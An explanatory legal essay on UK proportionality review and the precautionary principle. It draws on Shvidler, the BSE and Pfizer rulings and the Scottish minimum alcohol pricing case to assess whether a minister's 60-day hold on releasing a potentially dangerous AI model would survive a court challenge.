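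Eugene Shvidler is a British citizen and a long-time associate of the Russian businessman Roman Abramovich, according to REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules on Sanctions Proportionality* (2025). In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Foreign Secretary froze his assets worldwide, which made it a crime, with a few exceptions, for other people to deal with him. Four days later the Transport Secretary detained the *Phi*, a yacht in the London docks. Its ultimate owner, Sergei Naumenko, had no apparent political role or connection with the Russian government, and said he was losing substantial charter income. The government accepted that both measures interfered with Convention rights, so the dispute was about proportionality.

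In *Shvidler* (2025), nobody doubted the importance of restraining Russia, but it was much less clear how freezing one man's bank accounts would help. The UK Supreme Court majority accepted that neither ministers nor judges could fully understand what influences President Putin, or measure what any one sanction had achieved. They held that a less direct connection may be enough when the public interest is very important. Under the resulting test, as given in the court's press summary, the minister need only show "some plausible contribution" to the combined effect of all the measures.

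The majority reasoned that Naumenko would probably spend some of the yacht's charter income in Russia, and that losing such a prestigious possession might make him unhappy with the Russian regime. In Shvidler's case, the sanctions would signal to him and others close to the Russian elite that people who lend legitimacy to the government face consequences. Some of them might then distance themselves from it, or even oppose it. The majority did not expect Shvidler to endanger his family, but thought he could do more to press the people he knew.

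These are guesses about how several people might react to one another, and the government did not have to prove that any of them was right. A minister defending a release hold could offer something more concrete, such as a list of weaknesses that AISI had sent to network operators and the dates by which the operators expected to fix them. But if nobody had asked the operators to do anything, the minister would find even this generous test hard to pass.

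*Shvidler* might help the minister less than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Russia had already invaded Ukraine, so the hazard was certain and the court was dealing almost entirely with uncertainty about the sanctions' effect. With an AI model, both the hazard and the effect of delay may be uncertain, and a judge might want more than a plausible contribution to preventing a harm that may never happen. Second, the sanctions were part of a large international effort, so even a tiny contribution could count, whereas a British hold on its own would have little to add to. The minister's cumulative argument would be much more convincing if several countries agreed to delay the same kind of model.

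The majority found no less intrusive measure that would have worked. On fair balance, they accepted that the effect on Shvidler and his family was severe, open-ended and drastic, but said that sanctions often need to have such effects to work. The family could apply for licences to pay for their core needs, even if their luxury lifestyle and the children's private schooling suffered. Naumenko had lost the use of a luxury and could afford the upkeep. A company that waits 60 days to sell a product is in a much better position than Shvidler, though a small company might not survive the wait.

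The majority gave ministers "a wide margin of appreciation", or considerable room for judgment, on all four questions, largely because the case concerned foreign policy. But Public Law for Everyone reports that the majority also said a minister can consider everything relevant, reach a rational decision and still fail to strike a fair balance.

They also looked at evidence that the ministers filed after the original decisions, up to the court hearings, because the ministers had kept the sanctions under review. A minister who ordered a hold based on a four-page summary might therefore be able to rely on better test results from the following month. The developer could presumably rely on them too, if they showed the model was safer than it first seemed.

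### Lord Leggatt's dissent

Lord Leggatt agreed that the detention of the yacht was lawful, but would have set aside the sanctions on Shvidler. He thought the case for them was "so inadequate and lacking in credibility" that the government had not even shown a rational connection. He also criticised the grounds for choosing Shvidler, including his past link with the steel and mining company Evraz, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions in Shvidler and Dalston* notes. It is hard to see how a sanction could persuade someone to give up a position he has already left, although it might still discourage others from taking one.

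More broadly, he said that judges fail in their duty if they "simply rubber-stamp assertions made by the executive" when individual liberty is at stake. He accepted that ministers know more about foreign policy, but he did not think this made them better at deciding whether they had treated a particular person fairly. He thought judges were better suited to that task because they are independent, must give reasons that stand up to criticism, and have a special responsibility for liberty, while ministers naturally tend to favour the collective interest.

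He also disliked the phrase "fair balance", because it suggests a court can measure a benefit to society and a wrong to one person on the same scale. He would instead ask whether the interference is just, given its impact and the strength of the reasons for it. Shvidler could not use his own money anywhere in the world without the government's permission, even to buy food. Lord Leggatt called this oppressive and out of proportion to anything the sanctions could rationally achieve.

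Public Law for Everyone argues that Lord Leggatt was unfair to the majority, who said they were making their own assessment and gave weight to the government's view without adopting it automatically. It also doubts that his question about justice would differ much in practice from the usual balancing. Both criticisms seem right, but his argument about rational connection depends on neither point and is more useful to a developer. If a court accepts any story that could conceivably be true, almost every measure has a rational connection to its aim. Lord Leggatt wanted reasons a sceptical listener would find credible, and a minister would be wise to prepare for a judge who wants the same.

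### Appeals and later cases

The Supreme Court also considered how judges should decide appeals about proportionality. They can review the first judge's decision and intervene only if it contains a significant error or an unreasonable result, or they can decide afresh whether the measure is proportionate. The majority listed six factors favouring a fresh decision, including a point of general principle, a challenge to legislation, conflicting decisions in the lower courts and high importance to society. Review is more suitable when the courts have settled the main issues in earlier cases.

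The first challenge to a release hold would almost certainly deserve a fresh decision on appeal, as the sanctions cases did. Whichever side lost in the High Court, developer or minister, would then have a real second chance. By the tenth hold, the appeal judges might only check whether the High Court judge had made a serious mistake.

The majority suggested that the Court of Appeal might apply both approaches when it is unclear which is right. This works if both lead to the same answer. Public Law for Everyone points out that the Supreme Court did not explain what to do if the appeal judges think a measure is disproportionate but also think the first judge's contrary view was reasonable.

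*Shvidler* left the four questions in place. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* concludes that the judgment made the task clearer for judges hearing a case for the first time, but left appeal courts with a lot of discretion. In the majority's version of the test, a less intrusive measure has to work "without compromising" the aim, where Lord Reed had said "unacceptably compromising". Read literally, this would rule out every alternative that was even slightly less effective. But the majority presented the test as the established one, so they probably did not intend a change.

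*Bank Mellat* also remains good law on singling out one target and on giving notice. But since the 2025 case, a minister may need to show little about a measure's effects when its aim is vital and its results are impossible to measure. Lord Reed, who dissented in 2013, was in the majority in 2025. A developer would rely on the 2013 case to attack the choice of target, and the minister would rely on the 2025 case to defend an uncertain prediction.

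The Supreme Court has since used the test in a discrimination case, which the Work and Pensions Secretary won. 11KBW (2025) reports that the court again allowed a wide margin because the policy involved political judgment, and said that judges should be very slow to substitute their own view for Parliament's. That reasoning would help to defend an Act that made every frontier developer wait, but it would be less help to a minister who had used a discretionary power to stop one company.

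## What precaution means in law when the science is unsettled

A precautionary measure is a restriction that a public body imposes before anyone has established the existence, size or cause of the harm it fears. The precautionary principle is supposed to guide governments on when to do this. Its many versions fall mainly into a weak form, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay a restriction, and a strong form, under which anyone who wants to do something risky must first prove it safe.

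The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Scott (2018) explains in *Legal Aspects of the Precautionary Principle* that this version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and only tells governments not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Campaigners often mean the strong version. Green Alliance (2021), an environmental group, complained that the Environment Secretary, George Eustice, seemed not to understand the principle, which the group summarised as "we won't do/use things until there is strong evidence that they're safe".

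The difference matters most when there is hardly any evidence. Suppose the government testers in the invented case had run out of time and learned nothing about the model. Under the weak form, the developer could release the model because the minister would have no threat to point to, but under the strong form the developer would have to wait until it could show the model was safe.

### Where UK law has adopted each form

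In UK law, the weak form is a general principle for the environment and for food. Since November 2023, the *Environment Act 2021* has required ministers to have "due regard" to a policy statement on five environmental principles when they make policy. One of the five is the precautionary principle, but only "so far as relating to the environment".

The UK government's *Environmental principles policy statement* adopts the Rio definition and adds some limits. Ministers need "plausible evidence" of a risk of serious or irreversible damage and should not apply the principle speculatively. The greater the risk of serious damage, the less certainty they need before they act. They should not hold a new technology to a higher standard of safety than an old one with a comparable risk.

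None of this would help a minister much in defending a release hold. The duty does not cover individual regulatory decisions or policy on national security, and a break-in to a computer network does not damage the air, the water or wildlife. The duty could matter more for a policy on data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water.

The food rule is a better model for a hold. It comes from Article 7 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), an EU law that Great Britain kept after Brexit. The EU's own version still applies in Northern Ireland. An authority must first assess the available information. If it finds possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain, it may take provisional measures while it waits for better information. Those measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection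 requires, and the authority must review them within a reasonable time.

Parliament could copy most of Article 7 into an AI Act. A minister would then have to show only that harm was possible, but would also need a plan for finding out more. The 60-day hold in the invented case would fit that second requirement poorly if the testers stopped work the day the minister signed it.

Something like the strong form applies to products that need approval before sale, such as medicines and pesticides. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain has to give the regulator evidence of its safety, quality and effectiveness. Scott reports the European Commission's view that laws of this kind have "clearly reversed the burden of proof".

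Reversing the burden of proof can decide a case. Sweden challenged the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat in the EU courts. The court annulled the approval without requiring proof that paraquat was dangerous, because two studies with unfavourable conclusions were enough to raise a reasonable doubt about its safety.

Scott doubts that product approval schemes treat everything as dangerous until someone proves it safe. Legislators usually require approval for a class of products because they already have some reason to worry about it, such as known toxicity or novelty. Parliament could put frontier models in such a class, and developers would then have to prove the models safe. If Parliament only gave a minister the power to order holds, the minister would have to produce evidence to justify them.

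In 2021 a government taskforce chaired by Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, proposed replacing the EU's "precautionary approach" with a new "proportionality principle", the Law Gazette reported. In *Reforming framework for better regulation*, the government then asked the public whether to make that principle mandatory across British regulation, and in January 2022 it included proportionality among its own principles in *The Benefits of Brexit*. But Parliament had included the precautionary principle in the Environment Act, passed in November 2021, and Article 7 remains in force.

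The taskforce used "proportionality" to mean a policy of lighter regulation, not the four-stage test that judges apply. The Institute for Government's *Brexit may provide regulatory opportunities, but ministers can’t ignore the costs* described this policy as partly a more permissive reading of the precautionary principle, and criticised the taskforce's analysis as one-sided. In law, precaution and proportionality do not really conflict, and Article 7 requires both. Precaution concerns how early a government may act, while proportionality mostly concerns how far it may go.

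### Mad cow disease and the export ban

Two EU court cases are the usual authorities on how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. A UK judge could draw on them but need not follow them.

The first began on 20 March 1996, when the British government's independent advisers on BSE, or mad cow disease, reported that ten people under 42 had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The advisers had no direct evidence that the new variant came from cattle, but they could find no credible alternative and called exposure to BSE "the most likely explanation". A week later the European Commission banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and many products made from them to any country.

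Britain challenged the export ban, arguing that its own controls were working, since cases in cattle had fallen sharply, and that the Commission could have chosen a milder measure, such as an EU-wide ban on using the most infectious tissues. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). It held that when it is uncertain whether a risk to health exists or how large it is, the EU institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent" before acting.

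The judges thought the advisers' announcement had turned the link between BSE and the human disease from a "theoretical hypothesis" into a "possibility". Nine paragraphs later they called it a "probable link", so the judgment does not settle how strong the evidence had to be. They also accepted the ban on exporting bull semen and embryos because nobody had definitively excluded transmission from parent to offspring, a reason that on its own could justify banning almost anything.

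But the ban had much more to support it. The disease was fatal and incurable, the decision was urgent, and the Commission had made the ban temporary while scientists studied the new information. Britain's argument about its own controls also had a serious weakness. When unannounced inspections began in May 1995, they found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the rules.

The court asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate", which is a much easier test for the government than the one in *Bank Mellat*. The case is good authority that a minister can act on a serious possibility, but weaker authority on milder alternatives, because a UK judge deciding whether a hold was proportionate would examine them more closely.

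### The bar on hypothetical risk

The second case, *Pfizer*, set a minimum level of evidence for precautionary measures. For years, farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

The Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drugs, that the resistance would spread to people, and that doctors could then no longer rely on related antibiotics to treat dangerous infections. Nobody had proved this. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that evidence from Denmark did not justify a ban. Denmark then produced a study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new.

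In 1999 the President of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the ban, and the headline of the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) was that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The court upheld the ban in September 2002. It did not require conclusive proof, but it said that a government may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). The government must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as it can in the time available. It also may not insist on zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never do any harm.

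The evidence against virginiamycin was well above that limit. The Council could cite three scientific studies and worldwide observations of resistance, which is almost impossible to reverse once it spreads. Several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the practice immediately or gradually.

The Council could also disagree with its own scientific committee. The court held that scientists advise on the size of a risk, while politicians decide how much risk society should accept. But politicians who reject their experts' findings must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the experts' opinion. Segnana thinks this division of labour is right. It leaves a company with little protection if politicians choose a very low level of acceptable risk, because some evidence of danger is then enough to justify regulation. The company's main protection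 is that politicians must first get a proper scientific assessment.

In a companion case, Alpharma complained that the Council had banned its antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee about it at all, but it lost too. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could rely on what scientists already knew about other antibiotics of the same class. A minister might likewise use tests on one AI model as evidence about a similar one. The developer could answer that the two models had different training and safeguards, so results for one may be a poor guide to the other.

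### Hypothetical, plausible and quantified risks

A hypothetical risk is one that someone can describe but has no evidence for. Suppose someone worries that a new breakfast cereal will cause a nerve disease in 30 years. No animal study supports this, nobody can suggest how it would happen, and no similar food has done it. Under *Pfizer*, a government could not ban the cereal, even though the worry might turn out to be right.

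In March 1996 there was real evidence that BSE endangered people, but nobody knew how many would die. Even in 2000, estimates by Azra Ghani and colleagues in *Nature* ranged from 63 to 136,000 cases among people known to be genetically susceptible. The UK has since recorded 178 deaths. Governments most need the precautionary principle for plausible but unquantified risks like this one.

Researchers have measured how much the combined contraceptive pill raises the risk of blood clots. Each year, about two in every 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor taking the pill get a clot, compared with five to twelve in every 10,000 who take it, depending on the type of pill. A regulator can weigh those figures against the pill's benefits without any special rule about uncertainty.

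In the invented case, the risk is plausible but unquantified. The three successes in ten attempts give only the attack's success rate in a laboratory. The minister needs to know how likely criminals are to get past the safeguards, break into real, defended networks and do serious damage, and the file has no figure for that. The developer's lawyers would probably call the risk hypothetical, but it is more than conjecture because the actual model passed the test three times.

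### Alexy's weight formula

A plausible risk may be enough to justify some restriction, but a judge still has to decide whether it justifies the one imposed. Under the government's policy statement, the certainty required depends on how bad the feared harm is. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argued that the more seriously a restriction interferes with a right, the more certain the premises behind it must be. For example, a government needs better evidence to close a company down than to make it print a warning label.

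Alexy's weight formula combines the two ideas. For each side, it multiplies three things: how important the right or interest is in general, how badly it would suffer if the other side won, and how reliable the evidence for that is. For a release hold, the comparison would be:

Weight of the case for the hold = (importance × intensity × reliability for public safety) ÷ (importance × intensity × reliability for the developer)

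Alexy usually scores importance and intensity as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He scores reliability as 1 if the evidence is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if the claim is not evidently false. The hold is justified if his weight formula gives more than 1, and unjustified if it gives less.

Suppose the developer's property and the public's safety each have an importance of 2. The hold interferes moderately with the developer's property (2) and is certain to do so (1), so the weight on the developer's side is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The harm to the public without a hold would be serious (4). The result then depends on how reliable the evidence of that harm is.

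| Evidence that the hold would prevent serious harm | Public safety | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (1) | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 | 4 | Hold justified |
| Plausible (½) | 2 × 4 × ½ = 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Not evidently false (¼) | 2 × 4 × ¼ = 2 | 4 | Hold not justified |

The feared harm is equally bad in all three rows, but the result reverses as the evidence weakens. In a tie, Alexy would leave the choice to the legislature, so the hold would survive.

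Suppose the developer is a small company that would go bankrupt after 60 days without sales. The interference is then serious, so its score doubles to 8. Plausible evidence is no longer enough to justify the hold, and the minister would need certain evidence even to make the scores equal.

The reliability score also has to cover uncertainty about both the hazard and the effect of the hold, since the hold does no good unless the danger is real and the delay reduces it. If both are only plausible, each scores ½. One natural way to combine them is to multiply, which gives ¼, and the developer wins. Better tests might make the hazard certain, but that would raise the total only to ½, which is a tie. To win, the minister would also need evidence about what the delay would achieve.

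The closest thing in British law to this calculation is Lord Reed's version of fair balance, which also depends on how much the measure is likely to achieve. But UK judges don't give scores to rights or evidence, and ministers don't have to produce a number above 1.

### Objections and replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Long safety trials keep dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. Delaying the model in the invented case might likewise deprive a hospital of a tool that could find security holes in its network before criminals did. A rule against doing anything that could cause serious harm would therefore stop the developer from releasing the model and the minister from delaying it. Sunstein thought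 people overlook this because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and forget the others.

He did not object to the weak form, but thought it hardly needed saying. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagreed in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), arguing that the weak form matters because it rules out any decision-making method that cannot recommend action without probabilities. A department that refused to consider a hold without a figure for expected damage would be using such a method.

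Steel answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by requiring a government to apply the same standard of evidence to the precaution as to the danger. If a bare possibility of harm is enough to rule out the release, it is also enough to rule out the hold, so the government needs a stricter standard. If tests show that the model can break into networks, for example, while the harm from a 60-day delay is only a guess, a standard that requires some test evidence supports the hold without also forbidding it. When several precautions meet the standard, the government should choose the least burdensome, which is close to the legal question of whether a less intrusive measure was available.

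This reply works well when the evidence is much stronger on one side. It works less well if the developer can show that its model repairs networks as reliably as it breaks into them. There is then good evidence that both releasing the model and holding it back would cause harm, and the minister still has to decide which harm is worse.

Critics usually complain that the numbers in Alexy's formula are falsely precise. Nobody can show that public safety deserves a 2 rather than a 4, yet changing that one score would turn the tie in the table into a win for the minister. It is also doubtful whether lost sales and a hospital's safety belong on one scale. In *Shvidler*, Lord Leggatt had a similar worry about the phrase "fair balance".

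Alexy replied that the numbers only stand for ordinary judgments such as "moderate" and "serious", which lawyers already make and have to defend with reasons. He kept the scale crude because nobody can make much finer distinctions. That is a fair defence of the formula as a checklist, which would make a minister discuss how good the evidence is as well as how terrible a cyberattack would be. But his reply doesn't justify trusting the arithmetic in a close case.

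The formula can also give too much weight to speculative catastrophes. Suppose someone extends the scale and scores the loss of a city at 1,000. Even at a reliability of ¼, that would outweigh anything a company could lose, and many far-fetched claims would qualify for ¼ because they are not evidently false. A court that used the formula would need something like the *Pfizer* rule to exclude pure conjecture before weighing anything.

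## Minimum unit pricing: the evidence that satisfied the Supreme Court

UK judges have to decide, without a formula like Alexy's, when a prediction is good enough to justify a restriction. The Supreme Court did so in 2017, when it upheld Scotland's minimum price for alcohol. Everyone in the case accepted that heavy drinking was killing people, but the effect of the new price was uncertain because no country had yet tried one that covered every alcoholic drink in the shops, and the best evidence came from a computer model.

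The Scottish Parliament passed the Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act in 2012. A drink's minimum price is a set price per unit multiplied by the drink's strength and volume, according to *Court of Session rules on minumum alcohol pricing*, a note by the law firm CMS. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. At 50p a unit, a standard bottle of whisky (28 units) must cost at least £14, and a bottle of wine at 13% must cost at least £4.88. In 2017 just under half the alcohol sold in Scottish shops cost less than 50p a unit, according to Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* (2023). Pubs charged an average of £1.08 a unit, so the minimum price would mainly affect shops.

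The Act made the minimum price a condition of every licence to sell alcohol and let ministers set the figure. They proposed 50p. The Act also had a sunset clause, under which minimum pricing would end after six years unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it. Ministers had to report on its effects after five years.

### Five years in court

The Scotch Whisky Association and two European trade bodies, one for spirits and one for wine, challenged the Act before it came into force, mainly on trade grounds. While Britain was in the EU, a Scottish Act that breached EU law was "not law", as the Law Society of Scotland's *Alcohol pricing a measured response* puts it. EU law prohibited measures that hindered imports from other member states, unless the state could justify them on a ground such as protecting health. A minimum price hinders imports because it stops cheap foreign wine from competing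 on price. The Scottish Government therefore had to show that the measure was proportionate.

Lord Doherty rejected the challenge in the Court of Session in May 2013. Competition Bulletin's *Price-fixing by the State* (2013) argued that he had misapplied the proportionality test. The appeal judges sent six questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which replied in December 2015. According to the headline of its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-333/14* (2015), the legislation was unlawful "if less restrictive tax measures can be introduced". The court left the Scottish judges to decide whether such measures could be introduced.

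Both sides welcomed this answer, though MacCulloch (2015), in *Protecting Health, or Protecting Trade*, thought the whisky producers were probably a little happier. Bartlett (2016), in *Minimum Unit Pricing for Alcohol May Not Be a Proportionate Public Health Intervention*, doubted that the policy would survive. But the Scottish appeal judges upheld it in October 2016, and all seven Supreme Court justices agreed in November 2017. Lord Mance gave the reasons in *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017).

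### What the two sides agreed and what they fought over

By 2017 the main question left in dispute was whether a higher tax on alcohol would achieve the Act's aim as well as a minimum price would. The trade bodies accepted that the aim was legitimate and that a 50p minimum was an appropriate way to pursue it. The Scottish Government accepted that the Act would affect imports. It also had to assume that a tax rise would disrupt trade less, because Lord Doherty had found that it had not shown otherwise.

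These concessions affect how far the case can serve as a precedent. The Supreme Court never had to decide whether a computer model was good enough evidence that minimum pricing would work at all, because the industry no longer disputed that it would. A developer challenging a release hold would be unlikely to concede that a 60-day delay is a suitable way to prevent cyberattacks.

The answer on tax depended on how the judges described the aim. The government had told the EU Court that it wanted to reduce drinking both "in a targeted way" among people who drank dangerous amounts and among the population generally. If the aim is for everyone to drink less, a tax that makes every bottle more expensive looks at least as good as a minimum price. Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the EU Court, could not see why this wider effect should count against a tax. The EU Court agreed that the effect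 "cannot, in itself, justify the rejection" of one.

Lord Mance thought the words "in itself" left the government room to argue. Scottish ministers wanted to raise the price of the cheapest alcohol, because the people at greatest risk drank a lot of it, and to leave moderate drinkers mostly alone. From that point of view, a tax that raised prices for moderate drinkers would burden them without a matching benefit, and the government was entitled to avoid it.

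The trade bodies complained that the government had changed its aim during the case, from reducing dangerous drinking in general to helping very heavy drinkers in poverty. But the government's 2012 impact assessment had already reported that alcohol-related hospital discharges were about 7.5 times as high in the most deprived fifth of communities as in the most affluent. Lord Mance also held that the government could rely on a narrower aim in court if it fell within the original one.

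MacCulloch (2016), in *Minimum Unit Pricing in Scotch Whisky Association v Lord Advocate*, concluded that a government should state its aim specifically. The Scottish appeal judges came close to treating the measure as its own aim when they said the "fundamental problem" with a tax was "simply that it does not produce a minimum price". The much better reason for choosing a minimum price over a tax was the evidence about who would drink less, and who would pay more, under each policy.

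### The Sheffield model

That evidence came from researchers at the University of Sheffield, whom the Scottish Government had first commissioned in 2009. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of their model with a similar overall structure. The model starts with surveys of what different groups drink and what they pay for it. The researchers raise every price below the minimum up to the minimum, then use price elasticities to estimate how much less each group would buy. An elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If a group's elasticity for cider is −0.5, for example, a 20% price rise reduces the cider it buys by 10%. Finally, the researchers use medical studies of drinking and disease to estimate the resulting change in deaths and hospital admissions.

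The most important version was an April 2016 report, which used Scottish data and separated drinkers in poverty from the rest. It defined harmful drinkers as men who drank more than 50 units a week and women who drank more than 35. Hazardous drinkers drank less than that but more than 21 units a week for men or 14 for women.

| | Harmful drinkers in poverty | Other harmful drinkers |
|---|---|---|
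| Share of all drinkers | 1% | 6% |
| Average units a year | 4,499 | 3,348 |
| Alcohol-related deaths per 100,000 drinkers | 781 | 371 |
| Alcohol-related hospital admissions per 100,000 drinkers | 11,555 | 6,454 |
| Predicted fall in units a year with a 50p minimum | 681 | 181 |

The predicted effect was by far the largest among harmful drinkers in poverty, the small group with the highest death rate. They would cut their drinking by about 15%, compared with about 5% for other harmful drinkers. Across Scotland, the researchers predicted 2,036 fewer deaths and 38,859 fewer hospital admissions over the first 20 years, then 121 fewer deaths and 2,042 fewer admissions each year.

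They also calculated that alcohol taxes would need to rise by 28% to prevent as many deaths among hazardous and harmful drinkers combined as the minimum price would. To prevent as many among harmful drinkers alone, taxes would need to rise by 36%, because a tax affects everybody while a minimum price mostly affects people who buy cheap alcohol.

Even the 28% rise would distribute the benefits and costs differently from a minimum price. It would prevent more deaths among hazardous drinkers but fewer among harmful drinkers, particularly those in poverty. The average moderate drinker would spend £17 more a year under the tax and the average harmful drinker £152 more, compared with £2 and £6 more under the minimum price. These figures gave the government a specific answer to the industry's main argument. A tax could save as many lives, but they would be partly different people's lives, and millions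 of moderate drinkers would pay more than under a minimum price.

The industry could also cite a February 2016 paper in which the same Sheffield researchers estimated that, in England, a duty increase of only 13.4% would match the health effects of a 50p minimum. Lord Mance did not find the comparison illuminating, since Scots drink more than the English and in a different pattern. That seems right, given that a Scottish study was available. But another result in the English paper was more awkward for minimum pricing, because a tax of 22p on every unit of alcohol, whatever the drink, ranked with the 50p minimum as one of the two best policies for reducing health inequalities.

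Lord Doherty had relied on EU alcohol duty rules, which had seemed to prevent a tax that followed strength so closely. Lord Mance was prepared to assume, as the industry argued, that Scotland could have added such a tax. He had used figures to compare the 28% rise with the minimum price, but he did not do so for this tax. He said that it would still raise prices generally, including for expensive drinks and moderate drinkers. Given the aim he had accepted, that is probably a sufficient answer, but it rests on less evidence than his answer on the 28% rise.

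Supermarkets could also absorb a tax instead of raising prices. Many had sold alcohol at a loss to attract customers and made up the money on other products. The industry suggested banning sales below cost and setting the tax high enough to produce the desired price. Lord Mance thought this had obvious practical difficulties, and it would still raise alcohol prices generally.

### How much the government had to prove

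The EU Court set the standard of proof, and the Supreme Court applied it. The government had to support its case with appropriate evidence or analysis, and with "specific evidence substantiating its arguments". But it did not have to "prove, positively, that no other conceivable measure" could achieve the aim equally well. The judge had to examine the evidence objectively and ask whether "it may reasonably be concluded" that the measure was suitable and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Lord Mance took this wording to reflect that a court reviews someone else's decision rather than making it.

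Suppose four good studies compare a tax with a minimum price. Three favour the minimum price, but the judge finds the fourth more convincing. Under this standard the government still wins, as long as its conclusion is reasonable given all four studies. The Scottish appeal judges said it was "almost inevitable" that some evidence would point the other way.

This differs from rationality review because the government still had to justify the restriction with evidence on the particular points in dispute. Scotland would probably have lost if it had produced only a general report on the dangers of drink, with nothing on taxation. MacCulloch (2016) contrasts the case with an EU ruling from the same week on Germany's fixed prices for prescription medicines. Germany said they helped to keep pharmacies open across the country, but did not produce the evidence to show it, and the court ruled against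 the scheme.

The EU Court also allowed judges to take account of "scientific uncertainty" about a measure's effects. Lord Mance explained that this meant the difficulty even experts have in predicting how shoppers and markets will react, not uncertainty about chemistry or physics.

Lord Mance used the same reasoning against the industry's last argument, that nobody had studied what the Act would do to wine producers in countries such as Romania, Spain, Portugal and Italy. The industry's economists, George Yarrow and Christopher Decker, were confident that the Act would distort the market, but they had also written that its chains of consequences were "impossible to pin down with anything approximating total precision". He concluded that the industry was demanding an "unrealistic counsel of perfection" from the government. The available figures suggested a small effect. For example, about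 97% of the Bulgarian wine in Scottish shops sold for less than 50p a unit, but Bulgaria had only 0.3% of the market.

A minister defending a release hold could quote this passage if the developer complained that nobody had calculated what the delay would cost the wider economy. The passage would help much less if the missing information were easy to get. Nobody could know in 2012 how every wine importer would react to a new kind of price control, but a minister can ask a sample of network operators whether they could repair their systems in 60 days.

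### Evidence from after the Act

The April 2016 report appeared almost four years after the Act it helped to save. The government had admitted in its 2012 impact assessment that there was not enough data to model health effects by income group, which turned out to be the most important point in the case.

The EU Court had held that a judge should use all the material available on the date of the ruling, although the trade bodies wanted a cut-off date for new material. Domestic rules determine how far an appeal court can consider still later evidence, and the Scottish appeal judges admitted it in the interests of justice. Nobody disputed this by the time of the Supreme Court hearing. Lord Mance added that it would be "artificial, and even unfair" to let the industry use new studies to attack the Act while stopping the government from using them to defend it.

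The court could consider studies published after the Act was passed, because it was judging the legislation rather than the reasoning that led to it. The Scottish Government gained more from this than ministers did in *Shvidler*, because the Act was not yet in force and researchers had years during the litigation to fill the gap in the evidence.

A minister who ordered a hold on thin evidence might hope for similar luck, but 60 days is only enough time to finish some tests, not to carry out a new programme of research. The rule can also hurt the government. MacCulloch points out that if proportionality depends on current evidence, no court can settle it permanently, so a later study showing that a measure doesn't work puts its lawfulness back in doubt.

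### Why the sunset clause helped

Lord Mance called the sunset clause "a significant factor in favour of upholding" the policy. He accepted that minimum pricing was experimental, and the clause meant that the Scottish Parliament would have to justify continuing it in the light of experience. In *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* (2020), Beeston, Robinson and colleagues, who designed the official evaluation, also credit the clause with helping to defeat the challenge.

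A 60-day hold has the advantage of ending much sooner than the Scottish Act's six years. But the Act also required a review of its effects, much as the food rule in Article 7 requires a review of provisional measures. A court would probably look more favourably on a hold that required AISI, or somebody else, to publish what the delay had achieved. If the minister could renew the hold every 60 days without new evidence, the expiry date would be a weak safeguard.

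### Limits of the precedent

The trade bodies relied on a proportionality test from EU trade law, which UK courts no longer generally apply. A developer would most likely rely on Convention rights and the four questions from *Bank Mellat*.

Advocate General Bot had recommended a final stage that weighed the damage to trade against the benefit to health. The EU Court left this stage out, or at most treated it as part of the question of necessity, and Lord Mance found its reasoning hard to follow. He questioned whether the extent of a measure's damage to the market could be irrelevant as long as its aim was reasonable and nothing else would achieve it. But he very much doubted that a judge should ever tell a government that the deaths it hoped to prevent did not "merit" the disruption to trade. He thought health and trade were "essentially incomparable", and that legislators should decide how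 much value to put on health. If he did have to weigh them, he could not say that the harm to the market outweighed the expected benefit.

*Minimum Alcohol Pricing* (2018), an article in the Modern Law Review, argues that the justices sidestepped the EU Court's concerns about necessity, although it calls those concerns "arguably rather ill-considered". The criticism has some force. If no judge may compare lives with money, a government could justify closing an entire industry to prevent one death, as long as nothing milder would prevent it. A court applying *Bank Mellat* can't avoid the comparison, because fair balance is one of the four questions it must answer.

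The most important limit, which *Shvidler* shares, is that almost all the doubt was effect uncertainty. Scotland had decades of death certificates and hospital records to prove the harm, and the Sheffield researchers could multiply a predicted fall in drinking by a known relationship between drinking and death. The minister in the invented case has no equivalent figure linking test results to real break-ins, so a model of what a hold would achieve would have to start with a guess. The case shows that a court will accept a careful prediction about a remedy, but it is weak authority for accepting an equally uncertain prediction about the danger.

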